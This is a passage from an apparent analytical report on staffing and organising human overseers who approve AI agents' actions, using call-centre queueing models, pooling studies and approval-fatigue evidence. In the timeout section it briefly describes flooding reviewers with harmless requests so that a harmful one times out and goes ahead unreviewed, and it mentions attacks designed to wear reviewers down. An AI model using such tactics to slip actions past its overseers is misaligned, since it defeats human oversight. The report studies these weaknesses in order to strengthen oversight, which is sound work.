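| 10 | 12.5% | 6.8% | 38 seconds | 2.0 minutes |
| 11 | 8.3% | 3.0% | 25 seconds | 79 seconds |
| 12 | 5.3% | 1.1% | 16 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 13 | 3.2% | 0.3% | 10 seconds | 24 seconds |

Using T as the timeout rate, as in the earlier test of *SARC*'s reversibility window, is therefore far too pessimistic. With twelve overseers, it gives 58 timeouts in an eight-hour shift, but the true figure is about ten. Keeping the share of requests that time out below 1% takes thirteen overseers, rather than the fourteen calculated from T. Under Erlang C, once the wait for a new request rises above five minutes, an average of five more requests arrive before it falls below five minutes again, and each adds to the backlog. With a time limit, requests that are going to time out add no work for the overseers, so the wait falls sooner, and an average of 0.83 requests time out each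 time it rises above five minutes.

The slides *Designing a Telephone Call Center with Impatient Customers*, by Garnett, Reiman and Zeltyn, recommend replacing θ in the large-team formulas with the density of patience at zero, which is the rate at which requests time out just after they start to wait. For a fixed limit that rate is zero and the substitution fails, so the slides treat constant patience as a special case. Zeltyn shows that with constant patience, in large teams with more overseers than the load requires, the delay probability approaches Halfin and Whitt's value for a system without timeouts. Even with the department's twelve overseers and a fixed limit, 42% of requests wait, close to Erlang C's 45%.

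Shortening the limit lowers the mean wait but causes more requests to time out. If the developers cut it from five minutes to one, the mean wait with twelve overseers falls from 45 seconds to 10, while the share of requests that time out rises from 1.1% to 6.7%. Lengthening it to ten minutes would reduce timeouts to 0.14%. But a longer limit barely reduces timeouts when the team is too small. With eight overseers, going from five minutes to ten reduces them only from 21% to 20%, and the mean wait rises from 3.5 minutes to 8.1.

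### What the software does after a timeout

When a request times out, denying the action and going ahead with it have the same immediate effect on the queue because the request leaves either way, but they differ in who bears the risk.

Denial, the default in *SARC*, is cautious only if a wrongful denial does little harm. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) describes a case where wrongful denials did a great deal of harm. Missouri required applicants for food assistance to complete an interview, usually by telephone. The state's call centres were so congested that many applicants couldn't get through, and the state denied their applications. Nearly half of all denials were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview. In May 2024 a federal judge ruled that the system violated the applicants' right to due process.

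If the software goes ahead instead, each timeout becomes an action that nobody reviewed. With twelve overseers and a five-minute limit, about ten actions would go through this way in a shift. An attacker could also make agents send many harmless requests first, so that a harmful one timed out and went ahead. Going ahead is reasonable when the agent can act safely without advice, as Waymo says its cars usually do before an overseer answers.

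The software can also pass the request to a backup reviewer. With twelve overseers and a five-minute limit, the department would pass on 1.3 requests an hour, enough to occupy one backup 11% of the time. These requests tend to arrive in groups because they all come from busy moments, so the backup may be occupied when another arrives. The agent also loses five minutes before its request is passed on. If the backup belongs to the same team, passing the request on only returns it to the queue.

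An organisation can set different rules for different actions. For example, it can allow a change that is easy to undo, deny a payment, and escalate a question where both acting and waiting are dangerous.

### When timed-out requests come back

Software can also send the request again, which is called a retrial. Garnett and colleagues assume that callers who hang up never call back. If software resends the request, a timeout only postpones the work.

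If the agent resends the request at once, the request joins the back of the queue. No work has left the system, so the queue is as long as under Erlang C, and with twelve overseers the mean total wait is again 67 seconds. Some requests may wait much longer, because they lose their place at each timeout.

If the agent pauses long enough before retrying, the retrial behaves like a new request. As with requests that the first answer didn't resolve, total arrivals are new requests multiplied by 1/(1 − p), where p is now the share of requests that time out and are sent again. That share depends on total arrivals, so a spreadsheet has to repeat the calculation until the total stops changing. With twelve overseers and exponential patience, 5.3% of 120 requests an hour time out at first. If agents resend all of them, arrivals rise to about 127 an hour, which causes more timeouts and retrials. Arrivals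 settle at 130 an hour, with 7.6% timing out.

| Overseers | Time out, no retrials | Time out, all sent again | Total arrivals per hour with retrials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5% | no steady state | grows without limit |
| 11 | 8.3% | 14.9% | 141 |
| 12 | 5.3% | 7.6% | 130 |
| 13 | 3.2% | 4.0% | 125 |

A manager who wanted fewer than 10% of requests to time out would hire eleven overseers based on Erlang A, but would need twelve if agents kept resending each request until someone reviewed it. Ten could never catch up in that case, because they would have to review every request and the load is 10 erlangs.

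Retrials also inflate the arrival count in the log. With twelve overseers, the log would show 130 arrivals an hour, which at five minutes each gives a load of 10.8 erlangs. The true load is still 10, because the attempts that time out take up none of the overseers' time.

### Missouri's benefit call centres

Daw and colleagues built a model of repeat callers and fitted it to daily records that the court case had made public, from four of Missouri's call centres between 2021 and 2023. At the larger centres, more than half of callers hung up. In the model, some of these callers give up for good, some call back within hours and others call back after several days. Callers who get through may also have to return to supply missing documents, and successful applicants must renew their benefits after six months.

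The model treats callers as a continuous flow. This works for severely overloaded centres, but it leaves out the random variation that causes waits when a team has just enough staff. The records also don't identify repeat callers, so the researchers had to infer how many there were. At one centre that received 2,932 calls a day, they estimated that only 623 came from new applicants.

They then compared the staff required under their model with the number from Erlang A:

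| Calls per day | Staff on record | Mean wait under 1 minute: their model | Mean wait under 1 minute: Erlang A | Under 10% hang up: their model | Under 10% hang up: Erlang A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 228 | 32.5 | 52 | 13 | 52 | 8 |
| 2,932 | 52 | 194 | 125 | 174 | 107 |
| 2,397 | 72 | 217 | 203 | 195 | 177 |
| 712 | 51 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 56 |

The largest gap is at the smallest centre, where Erlang A gives eight people instead of 52, a shortfall of 85%, but this is weak evidence about redialling. The centre's 228 daily calls lasted about 21 minutes each, a load of only 8.8 erlangs over a nine-hour day. With 32 people answering, almost nobody should have waited, yet the average wait was 4.4 minutes. Redials can't explain this, because the 228 calls already include them. More likely, many of the people on record were doing other work.

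The centre with 2,932 calls is a better test, and there Erlang A underestimates the staff needed by 36% to 39%. Even this gap does not come mainly from people who hang up and redial. They lengthen the queue while a centre is overloaded, but they stop redialling once they get through, so in the model the redial rate doesn't change the number of staff needed to end the overload. That number depends on how many people return after an interview, with documents or for a renewal. If the centre answered more calls, it would enrol more people and later receive more renewals, which are missing from the call volume used for Erlang A. The size of this effect is uncertain because Daw and colleagues had to assume what share of interviews succeed.

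Similarly, answering an AI agent's request can lead to further questions. An agent whose request times out may abandon the task, while one that gets an answer carries on and asks again later. The number of requests logged during an understaffed period is therefore lower than the number a larger team would receive.

The state had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to bring waits below two minutes. In the model, 50 more would be enough if interviews took half as long.

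### When more people answer as the queue grows

Erlang A can also be too pessimistic. *Erlang-S* (Azriel, Feigin and Mandelbaum, 2018) examined how many call-centre staff were available from moment to moment. People at work may be on a break, in a meeting or serving another queue, and some of them return when calls build up. At a US bank, the number of people on calls rose from 44 to 61 in about eleven minutes as demand grew.

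In their model, Erlang-S (the S is for servers), the number of people present is constant, but each person can become available or unavailable. After a call, a person either stays available or leaves the queue for a while. Someone who is away may return when a new call arrives or at any time while callers are waiting.

They estimated the model from one service at an Israeli call centre in 2004 and tested it on the first half of 2005. About eleven people were present, but on average fewer than six were available. In the test period, 9.4% of callers hung up. Erlang-A, using the average number available, predicted 14.2%, while Erlang-S predicted 9.6%.

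Much of the improvement was possible without the new model. Azriel and colleagues entered everyone present into Erlang A and counted the time away after each call as part of the call, which raised the average call from about four minutes to over seven. Erlang A then predicted that 9.3% of callers would hang up, and its typical error was only slightly larger than that of Erlang-S. The same correction failed at a second service, where staff also answered another type of call. There, the corrected Erlang A predicted that 31% of callers would hang up, but only 11% did, close to the 12% that Erlang-S predicted.

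Erlang-S did not stay accurate for long. In the second half of 2005, its more detailed version predicted 11.5% at the first service, where the true figure was 6.0%, and 12.7% at the second, where it was 21.5%. Staffing and call lengths had changed at the first service, where re-estimating a simpler version every 30 days reduced the errors.

The two studies find opposite errors because Erlang A holds both demand and staffing constant. In Missouri, answering more calls would have brought in more work later, so Erlang A recommended too few people. In Israel, extra people came to the phones when the queue grew, so fewer callers hung up than Erlang A predicted.

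The direction of the error also depends on which staff count a manager enters. Azriel and colleagues used the average number available, which leaves out the people who could come back. At Missouri's smallest centre, the count entered into Erlang A included everyone on record, even people who probably weren't answering calls, and the model predicted almost no waiting.

A team of overseers with other duties has the same problem. Suppose the department has twelve people on duty, but only ten are available on average. With exponential patience, Erlang A predicts that 12.5% of requests will time out with ten overseers and 5.3% with twelve. If the other two return whenever the queue grows, the true figure should be between these.

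## What is gained by merging separate teams into one pool

The example company has four departments, each with its own team of 13 overseers. Together they employ 52 people for a load of 40 erlangs, and requests wait 29 seconds on average. If the four teams shared one queue, 45 people could handle the same load with an average wait of 20 seconds.

### Why one overseer sits idle while another team's requests wait

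Suppose Ana and Ben each have their own queue, and each receives half the requests and is busy half the time. With five-minute reviews, the average wait is five minutes. If they share a queue, it falls to 1 minute and 40 seconds, although neither works any faster. The wait is longer with separate queues because Ben can't help when Ana has several requests waiting and he has none.

Under Erlang C, each of the four departments' teams has requests waiting 22% of the time and at least one overseer free 71% of the time. If the departments' requests are independent, then 62% of the time an agent is waiting in one department while an overseer is free in another.

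Merging also smooths demand. When one department has an unusually busy five minutes, the other three probably don't, so the ups and downs partly cancel. *Efficiency evaluation for pooling resources in health care* calls this the portfolio effect, after the way a mixed portfolio of shares varies less than a single share.

Engineers assumed that pooling helps long before anyone proved it in general. In *Resource Sharing for Efficiency in Traffic Systems*, Smith and Whitt (1981) proved that merging two Erlang C teams with the same mean review time never increases the average wait, whatever the size and load of each. They showed that, with the same number of requests present, the merged team finishes requests at least as fast as the two separate teams combined, because it never has a free overseer while a request is waiting.

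The theorem covers the average over all requests, so merging can still lengthen the wait for a single department. Suppose one department has 16 overseers, another has 11, and each has a load of 10 erlangs. Merging them cuts the second department's average wait from 3.4 minutes to 4 seconds, but raises the first department's from 3 seconds to 4.

The proof also assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however long the queue is. Smith and Whitt warn that pooling can do harm when the rate depends on the queue, as it does when agents can't send another request while they wait. Pooling still helps in this example, where the machine-repair model gives an average wait of 20 seconds with four teams of 13 and about 14 seconds with one pool of 45.

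### How many people the four departments need

The company can use the merger to shorten waits, to save wages, or to do some of both:

| Arrangement | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teams of 13 (52 people) | 77% | 29% | 29 seconds |
| One pool of 52 | 77% | 5% | 1 second |
| One pool of 46 | 87% | 27% | 13 seconds |
| One pool of 45 | 89% | 34% | 20 seconds |
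| One pool of 44 | 91% | 43% | 32 seconds |
| One pool of 43 | 93% | 54% | 54 seconds |

The pool needs at least 45 people to match the separate teams' mean wait. That is seven fewer than before, which saves €280 an hour at €40 an hour each. The share of requests that have to wait rises from 29% to 34%, but the average wait among those requests falls from 100 seconds to one minute. A manager who wants to keep the share of requests that wait from rising would need 46 people.

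### The √m rule

The saving follows from square-root staffing. If one team has a load of R, its safety staffing is β√R. Merging m such teams gives a load of mR, so at the same service grade the pool needs

N = mR + β√(mR) = mR + √m × β√R

Merging m equal teams therefore multiplies one team's safety staffing by √m, while keeping them separate multiplies it by m. *Economies of Scale* compares this growth rule with two others. Keeping N/R constant gives the pool of 52, and keeping N − R constant gives the pool of 43.

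The number of people saved per department grows more slowly as more departments join:

| Departments merged (m) | Overseers, separate teams | Overseers, one pool | Spare people per department | Mean wait in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 3 | 29 seconds |
| 4 | 52 | 46 | 1.5 | 13 seconds |
| 16 | 208 | 172 | 0.75 | 6 seconds |

Merging four departments saves 1.5 people in each. Merging four of those pools saves only another 0.75 per department. No merger can save more than three per department, because each department still has enough work for ten overseers. Most of the benefit therefore comes from combining a few small teams, and a company that already has a pool of several hundred gains little by enlarging it.

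Unequal teams follow the same pattern. At the same β, the pool's safety staffing is the square root of the sum of the squares of each team's safety staffing. A department with three spare people and one with four would need five spare people between them instead of seven.

The rule also means that small and large teams shouldn't have the same utilisation target. *Understanding the Efficiency of Multi-Server Service Systems* shows that the appropriate utilisation rises with the number of servers and falls when arrivals or service times vary more. At the service grade used here, the right target is 77% for a team of 13 and 93% for a team of 172, so setting it at 90% for every team would overload the small ones.

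### When some reviews take much longer than others

Merging can lengthen the average wait if the groups have very different review times, because quick requests get stuck behind slow ones. Smith and Whitt give an extreme example with two queues. Each queue has one server, which is busy half the time, and an average of one request waiting or being served. If the requests in one queue are rare and long enough, merging the two can make the average number of requests in the system arbitrarily large.

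Van Dijk and van der Sluis (2008), in *To Pool or Not to Pool in Call Centers*, worked through a milder case. One person takes one-minute calls and another takes ten-minute calls, and each is busy 83% of the time. The table shows average waits in minutes:

| Arrangement | One-minute calls | Ten-minute calls | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate queues | 2.50 | 25.00 | 4.55 |
| One shared queue | 6.15 | 6.15 | 6.15 |
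| Short calls may use the other person when free | 1.80 | 25.20 | 3.92 |
| Best rule based on queue lengths | 2.24 | 10.03 | 2.95 |

Sharing the queue raises the overall average by a third, because 91% of the calls are short. The last two arrangements do better than both full pooling and full separation because they let idle people help while limiting how often a long call blocks short ones.

Van Dijk and van der Sluis divide the effect of merging two equal teams into two factors. If the long jobs take k times as long as the short ones and each type brings the same load, then

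merged wait / separate wait ≈ P × (k + 1)²/(4k)

P is the ratio of the merged wait to the separate wait if all the jobs were alike, and the second factor is the penalty for mixing them. For k = 10 the penalty is about 3, so merging reduces the average wait only if P is below a third. Larger teams usually meet this condition because P falls as teams grow. In simulations with k = 10 and 90% utilisation, merging two teams of ten raised the average wait from 38 to 43 seconds. Merging two teams of twenty made no difference to the wait, and merging two teams of thirty shortened it slightly.

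In the example company, suppose one department's reviews take two minutes and another's take twenty. Each has a load of 10 erlangs and 13 overseers. By Kingman's approximation, merging these two departments changes the waits as follows:

| | Separate teams | One pool of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-minute reviews | 11 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Twenty-minute reviews | 1.9 minutes | 16 seconds |
| All requests | 21 seconds | 16 seconds |

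The quick requests wait five seconds longer, which would rarely matter. Their wait rises only when the other department's reviews take more than about seven times as long as theirs. The increase would be larger at higher utilisation, so a manager should check the average wait for each type as well as for the whole pool.

### What overseers have to know about other departments

The calculations so far assume that any overseer can answer any request equally well. The results in *Operating Imperfect AI* also cover nested skills, where a more senior reviewer can do everything a junior one can. Departments' skills don't usually nest this way. Someone who reviews payments may know nothing about database changes, and would have to learn what each agent is doing and which mistakes would be serious.

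The gain from pooling can disappear quickly if unfamiliar requests take longer to review. With a pool of 45, adding five seconds to the average five-minute review would push the mean wait back to 29 seconds, and adding 38 seconds would raise the load to the size of the team. The mean wait would return to 29 seconds after an extra 26 seconds per review with a pool of 48, and after an extra 54 seconds with all 52 people. Delays of this size are plausible, because people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took 23 seconds longer to decide when they saw the agent's full history instead of a short description.

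Nobody seems to have measured how much longer overseers take with agents they don't know. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most oversight experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI systems in real settings has only begun. A company could measure the difference by sending a few of each department's requests to another team and comparing the two teams' response times. It should also compare their error rates, since an overseer less familiar with an agent may answer just as fast but less accurately. People may also work more slowly in a shared queue for reasons unrelated to how well they know the agents.

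One compromise is to keep the teams and share only the requests that have waited a while. The Dutch motoring association ANWB considered linking its four regional call centres, whose staff knew their own regions best. Van Dijk and van der Sluis report three options:

| Arrangement | Answered within 30 seconds | Calls sent to another region |
|---|---|---|
| Separate centres | 73% | none |
| Send a call elsewhere as soon as it would have to wait | 98% | 60% |
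| Send it elsewhere after 28 seconds | 96% | 20% |

The third option keeps four-fifths of calls with local staff and loses only two percentage points. But the association chose a 28-second delay so that redirected calls could still meet the 30-second target, and the score doesn't show that each of those callers waited almost the full time. For AI agents, it would be better to set the delay by comparing the harm from waiting with the harm from a less informed answer.

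### A second skill captures much of the gain

Overseers don't all need to learn every department's work. If the example company pairs its departments and trains each overseer for both departments in a pair, it has two pools of 26, and the average wait falls from 29 seconds to 7. Training all 52 people for everything would reduce the wait to 1 second, so teaching each person one extra department's work gives more than three-quarters of the possible improvement.

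The choice of pairs also matters. If departments A and B share one pool and C and D share another, C's overseers can't help when A and B are both busy. The company could instead train some people for A and B, others for B and C, others for C and D, and the rest for D and A. When A is busy, people trained for A and B can take more of its requests, while those trained for B and C take over their work in B.

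Wallace and Whitt (2005), in *A Staffing Algorithm for Call Centers with Skill-Based Routing*, simulated call centres with limited training of this kind. When each person had two skills in suitable combinations, the centre performed almost as well as if everyone had every skill. This result requires that service times don't depend on the type of call or who answers it, so it would be weaker if overseers were much slower at their second skill.

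Cross-training part of the staff also helps. *Mathematical Models and Solution Approach for Staff Scheduling with Cross-Training*, a thesis that used a company's call-centre data, estimated that training 30% to 40% of the workforce in two of nine skills each would save 4% to 9% of staffing costs and improve service.

Once teams are merged, the software must assign requests carefully. Koole and Mandelbaum describe in *Queueing Models of Call Centers* (2002) how a common routing method can give a call that several people could take to the last free person with a scarce skill. The opposite mistake is to hold specialists back too strictly. At one fairly large call centre, staff were busy only about 80% of the time at the daily peak. Gans and colleagues think this was because specialists weren't allowed to take ordinary calls.

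### When every department is busy at once

The √m rule depends on demand for overseers fluctuating independently in each department. Agents in different departments often run on the same AI model and use the same software, so an update or an outage can make them all need help at once, leaving no department with spare overseers to lend. The blackout that stranded Waymo's cars similarly made cars across a city need help at the same time.

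The variance of a sum shows how much this matters. Suppose each department's load has variance σ², and any two departments have correlation η, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the total is the sum of the m variances plus a covariance of ησ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of departments:

variance of total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ησ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)η)

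Safety staffing should be proportional to the standard deviation, so merging multiplies it by

√(m × (1 + (m − 1)η))

This equals √m when η is 0 and m when η is 1. At a correlation of 1, the pool needs as many spare people as the separate teams did, and merging saves nobody. The table assumes that three spare people are right for each department on its own:

| Correlation (η) | Spare people, 4 departments | Spare people, 16 departments |
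|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 19.0 |
| 0.25 | 7.9 | 26.2 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 35.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 48.0 |

A correlation of 0.1 between departments has little effect on the spare staff needed when four merge, but it adds more than half when sixteen do. The number of pairs of departments grows much faster than the number of departments, so even a weak correlation eventually becomes the main factor in how many spare staff are needed. At a correlation of η, the spare staff per department can't fall below 3√η, however many departments merge. When η is 0.25, this minimum is 1.5 people, half of what a separate team needs.

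Inventory managers face the same problem when deciding whether to keep stock in one warehouse or several. In *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem*, Eppen (1979) derived the cost of combining uncertain demand from several places and found that it depends on the correlations between the demands as well as on their means and variances.

The loads of large departments tend to be more correlated than those of small ones. Suppose a common cause makes every department's load swing by about 10%, on top of independent Poisson variation. For departments with a load of 10 erlangs, the correlation is only 0.09, because the chance variation within each one is much larger than the common swing. For departments with a load of 100 erlangs, it is 0.5. Departments could therefore look independent in a pilot with a few agents each, but be correlated in the full system.

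A manager can estimate the correlation from hourly request counts, after subtracting the usual pattern for the time of day. The estimate can be too low if the counts come from a quiet month with no outage.

### Why a large, busy pool is fragile

Spare people make up a smaller percentage of a large pool. A separate team of 13 can handle 30% more work than its average load before it falls behind. The pool of 45 can handle only 12.5% more, and the pool of 172 that serves sixteen departments can handle 7.5% more. Chance variation also shrinks in percentage terms as the pool grows, but forecast errors don't. If a new version of the agents' software sends overseers 10% more requests, the load rises by 10% in a pool of any size.

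| Arrangement | Spare capacity | Mean wait as forecast | Mean wait with 10% more requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teams of 13 | 30% | 29 seconds | 70 seconds |
| One pool of 52 | 30% | 1 second | 6 seconds |
| One pool of 48 | 20% | 6 seconds | 34 seconds |
| One pool of 46 | 15% | 13 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
| One pool of 45 | 12.5% | 20 seconds | 4.2 minutes |
| One pool of 172, sixteen departments | 7.5% | 6 seconds | no steady state |

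These are long-run averages. The pool of 45 would need many hours at the higher load to reach 4.2 minutes, so a busy hour would do less harm than a lasting change in the agents' behaviour. Even so, a company that isn't sure its forecast is accurate to within a few per cent should give up part of the saving in staff. A pool of 48 still has four fewer people than the separate teams, with shorter waits both at the forecast load and at 10% above it.

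Absences have the same effect as extra requests. Koole and Mandelbaum studied a half-hour at a call centre with 223 people at work. Using Erlang A, they estimated that losing five of them, about 2%, would nearly double both the average wait and the share of callers who hung up. The 223 people could keep up only because some callers hung up. If none had, the average wait would have been almost seven minutes even with 225 people.

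In a merged pool, one department's decisions also affect the others. *SARC* argues that developers can't choose an escalation rule independently of staffing. With separate teams, a department that doubles its requests overloads only its own 13 overseers. In a pool of 52, the same change raises the total load to 50 erlangs and the average wait to 1 minute and 45 seconds, which is far better for that department but worse for the other three. In a pool of 45, the queue would grow without limit and delay everyone. Departments that share a pool therefore need to agree on changes to their asking thresholds.

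The company also needs a plan for days when the load exceeds the forecast. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable review load per person for each level of risk and tracking how long requests have been queued. Its suggestions for handling overload include adding reviewers and pausing low-priority agents. If requests to the pool of 45 rose by 10%, pausing 44 of the 480 agents would bring the load back to 40 erlangs.

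## How people behave when they share a queue

The pooling gain calculations assumed that an overseer averages five minutes per request whether the queue belongs to one team or to the whole company. But people may work more slowly when others share responsibility for the queue, even on familiar requests.

### Evidence that shared queues slow people down

At a supermarket in Shanghai, some tills have their own queue and others stand in pairs that share one. The two kinds alternate along the checkout area, and the store assigns cashiers to tills at random, which creates a natural experiment. *Impact of Queue Configuration on Service Time* (Wang and Zhou, 2018) used video recordings and till records to time 4,305 transactions there over two days in June 2014. With the same number of customers waiting, cashiers who shared a queue took about 10.7% longer per customer than those with their own.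 Customers bought similar baskets in both kinds of queue, and cashiers had no steps they could skip, so the difference probably came from the cashiers' pace.

Cashiers also worked faster when more people were waiting. The first waiting customer cut service time by about 8.4%, the second by another 6.5% and the third by another 4.6%, though this may be partly because customers in a long queue have more time to get their payment ready. The shared queues were slightly longer on average, which partly offset the slowdown and left service 6.9% slower overall.

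A hospital in northern California found a larger effect when it changed how its emergency department assigned patients to doctors. Before August 2008, patients sat in a common waiting room, and a nurse assigned each one to a doctor only when a bed became free. Afterwards, the nurse assigned a doctor as soon as the patient had been assessed. Each doctor now had six beds and could see on a screen which waiting patients were theirs. Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013), in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, analysed 231,081 visits from before and after the change. They used the department's area for minor cases, where assignment did not change, as a comparison.

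In the published version of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, separate queues shortened the average stay by 17%, or 39 minutes for a patient of medium severity. The wait for a doctor fell by 9%, or four minutes. The 2013 draft estimated a 10% reduction in the stay, so the size of the effect depends on the statistical method. Doctors did not order significantly fewer X-rays or admit significantly more patients to the hospital, and deaths in the department did not rise.

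The hospital's old system was not a true pool, however, because nurses assigned patients to doctors in strict rotation, even when one doctor was overloaded and another was free. The change also gave doctors their own beds and nurses, which may have helped as much as the separate queues did.

Experiments can isolate the queue's effect from such changes, but their results conflict. In *Humans Are Not Machines*, Shunko, Niederhoff and Rosokha (2018) had people play a supermarket cashier alongside three simulated colleagues. For each customer, the player moved five sliders to match the prices of five items. Among 113 online participants on flat pay, the median time was 15.6 seconds with separate queues and 18.0 seconds, or 15% longer, with a shared one.

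Two teams later repeated the online version with 246 and 252 people, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Long and Tong (2023), in *Replication Report for "Humans Are Not Machines"*, report medians of 21.7 seconds with separate queues and 21.9 with a shared one in the first repeat, and 24.6 and 24.2 in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants earned $3 instead of $1.25 and worked more slowly than the original group. The pandemic prevented a repeat of the original study's laboratory version.

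The slowdown is therefore plausible but not certain, and its size varies with the work. None of these studies involved people who review AI agents' requests.

### Why people might slow down

In a shared queue, workers who finish early get their next request sooner, so a slow worker leaves more of the work to colleagues. Psychologists call this kind of free-riding "social loafing". The Shanghai cashiers had a reason to compete for customers because they earned a bonus for each transaction, but the bonus was apparently too small to outweigh the extra effort.

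Free-riding explains less of the hospital's result. Wang and Zhou point out that nurses assigned patients in rotation, so a slow doctor received as many as a fast one. Under the old system, a doctor could still work slowly towards the end of a shift and leave people in the waiting room for the next one, and the 2013 draft reports some evidence of this. The published paper gives more weight to ownership. Doctors who knew which patients were theirs did more to move them through the department, and a bed they cleared went to their own next patient.

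In two online experiments with medical tasks, Song, Armony and Roels (2024, *Queue Configurations and Operational Performance*) found that participants worked faster, and no less accurately, when they had their own queue than when they shared one. This was partly because people with their own queue were less likely to underestimate how much work was waiting. But feeling responsible for the cases in the queue slowed people down, possibly because it distracted them from the case in hand. People who were moved from separate queues to a shared one kept their faster pace.

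*Pooling Queues with Strategic Servers* (Armony, Roels and Song, 2021) models workers who choose their own pace. The model penalizes each worker separately for the time their customers spend waiting and being served, to represent how much the worker cares about each. Pooling then loses most of its advantage. One possible explanation is that a worker who hurries only because customers are waiting has less reason to hurry once pooling has shortened the queue.

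In this model, the choice between shared and separate queues makes almost no difference to the average total time unless workers both care so little about customers that they choose a pace that keeps them busy nearly all the time, and care much more about the customer in front of them than about those waiting. Separate queues are then considerably faster. They gain a further advantage if having their own queue makes workers care about waiting customers.

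In the model, pooling is the better choice when workers have little control over how long a task takes. In an article for the business school website INSEAD Knowledge, Song, Roels and Armony contrast a survey of ten yes-or-no questions with the work of a doctor, who must judge how much time each patient needs. By this reasoning, a company could safely pool agents' requests for missing passwords, but questions about which design an agent should use are better candidates for separate queues.

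### How much slowing cancels the gain

Merging a company's four teams of 13 into a pool of 52 cuts the average wait from 29 seconds to 1, so a request takes 5 minutes and 1 second in total instead of 5 minutes and 29 seconds. If reviews then took 54 seconds longer, the wait would return to 29 seconds. But longer reviews also delay the agents directly, so a much smaller slowdown would cancel the gain in total time.

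With reviews a fraction x longer, the mean review time becomes 5(1 + x) minutes and the load becomes 40(1 + x) erlangs. Putting both into the Erlang C formula and raising x until the pool does no better than the separate teams gives the break-even points:

| Size of the pool | Slowdown that cancels the gain in total time | Slowdown that cancels the gain in waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 7.9% | 18.0% |
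| 48 | 4.8% | 8.7% |
| 45 | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Before pooling, agents waited only 29 seconds for a five-minute review. Even if pooling eliminated that wait, a 9.5% increase in review time would cancel the saving.

If the overseers slowed down by 6.9%, like the Shanghai cashiers overall, the pool of 52 would still be about four seconds faster per request than the separate teams. A slowdown of 10.7% would make it 12 seconds slower, even though the wait would be only 8 seconds. The higher figure is probably the better guide for a large pool. The supermarket's shared queues were longer than its separate ones, which made the cashiers work faster, but a pool of 52 would usually have no queue.

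A company that uses the merger to cut staff can tolerate much less of a slowdown. In a pool of 45, a slowdown of 6.9% would raise the average wait from 20 seconds to about a minute and a half. The company could test for a slowdown by pooling two departments first and comparing review times for the same types of request before and after.

Very small teams can tolerate more, because they have more waiting to save. Wang and Zhou derive the break-even point for two people with separate queues who merge them. If ρ is the share of time each was busy before the merger, and d is their speed afterwards as a fraction of their old speed, merging reduces the total time only if

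d > (1 − ρ + √((1 − ρ)² + 4ρ²)) / 2

For Ana and Ben, who are each busy half the time, the right-hand side is 0.81, so their average review could grow from 5 minutes to almost 6.2 minutes before sharing a queue made agents worse off. At 90% utilisation it could grow only to about 5.3 minutes, because any slowdown at that load lengthens the queue sharply.

### Workload changes both speed and errors

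Shorter reviews are an improvement only if overseers still make the right decisions. *Operations Systems with Discretionary Task Completion* points out that when workers decide how long to spend on a task, they can handle a rush by lowering quality. If overseers do this, the queue stays short while their decisions get worse.

Hospital records show that service can speed up when workload rises. In *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, Kc and Terwiesch (2009) studied about 3,000 heart and chest surgery patients at a large American teaching hospital, and over 17,000 trips by the porters who move patients. When the porters' load rose by 20%, each trip took about half a minute less. When the surgical unit's load rose by 10%, patients' stays were about two days shorter, a drop of roughly 20%. These early discharges were associated with a small increase in deaths.

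People could not keep up the faster pace. After a week in which the surgical unit's load was 1% above average, patients stayed about six hours longer. A 10% increase in the study's measure of accumulated overwork was associated with a 2% rise in the risk of death. The data come from one hospital, and busy weeks may differ from quiet ones in ways the researchers could not measure.

Overseers probably tire at a different rate than surgeons, but a manager should expect the same pattern. Reviews may speed up during a short rush but slow down after a long one, when the team needs to clear the backlog.

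### Approval fatigue

Someone who approves hundreds of harmless actions may stop reading them, even when there is no queue, a habit known as approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic have both named it as a central weakness of approving actions one by one. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

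Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the actions are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, the company had an outside firm run a study with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

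Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% of testers caught it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and had no project of their own to protect. People might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automatic check. But the effect is so large that these reservations probably don't explain most of it.

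The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Having people approve every action on top of such a check would therefore add a lot of work for very little safety, unless they read more carefully than the testers did.

In one department of the example company, thirteen overseers each handle about nine requests an hour and reach their fiftieth after five and a half hours. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, the department would receive about one dangerous request a shift. At the testers' average rate, the overseers would approve six out of seven of them. Five-minute reviews should be more careful than the testers' quick decisions, but no comparable trial has measured by how much.

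Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This gap suggests that people pay closer attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones, but it doesn't prove it, because plans may simply contain more to disagree with.

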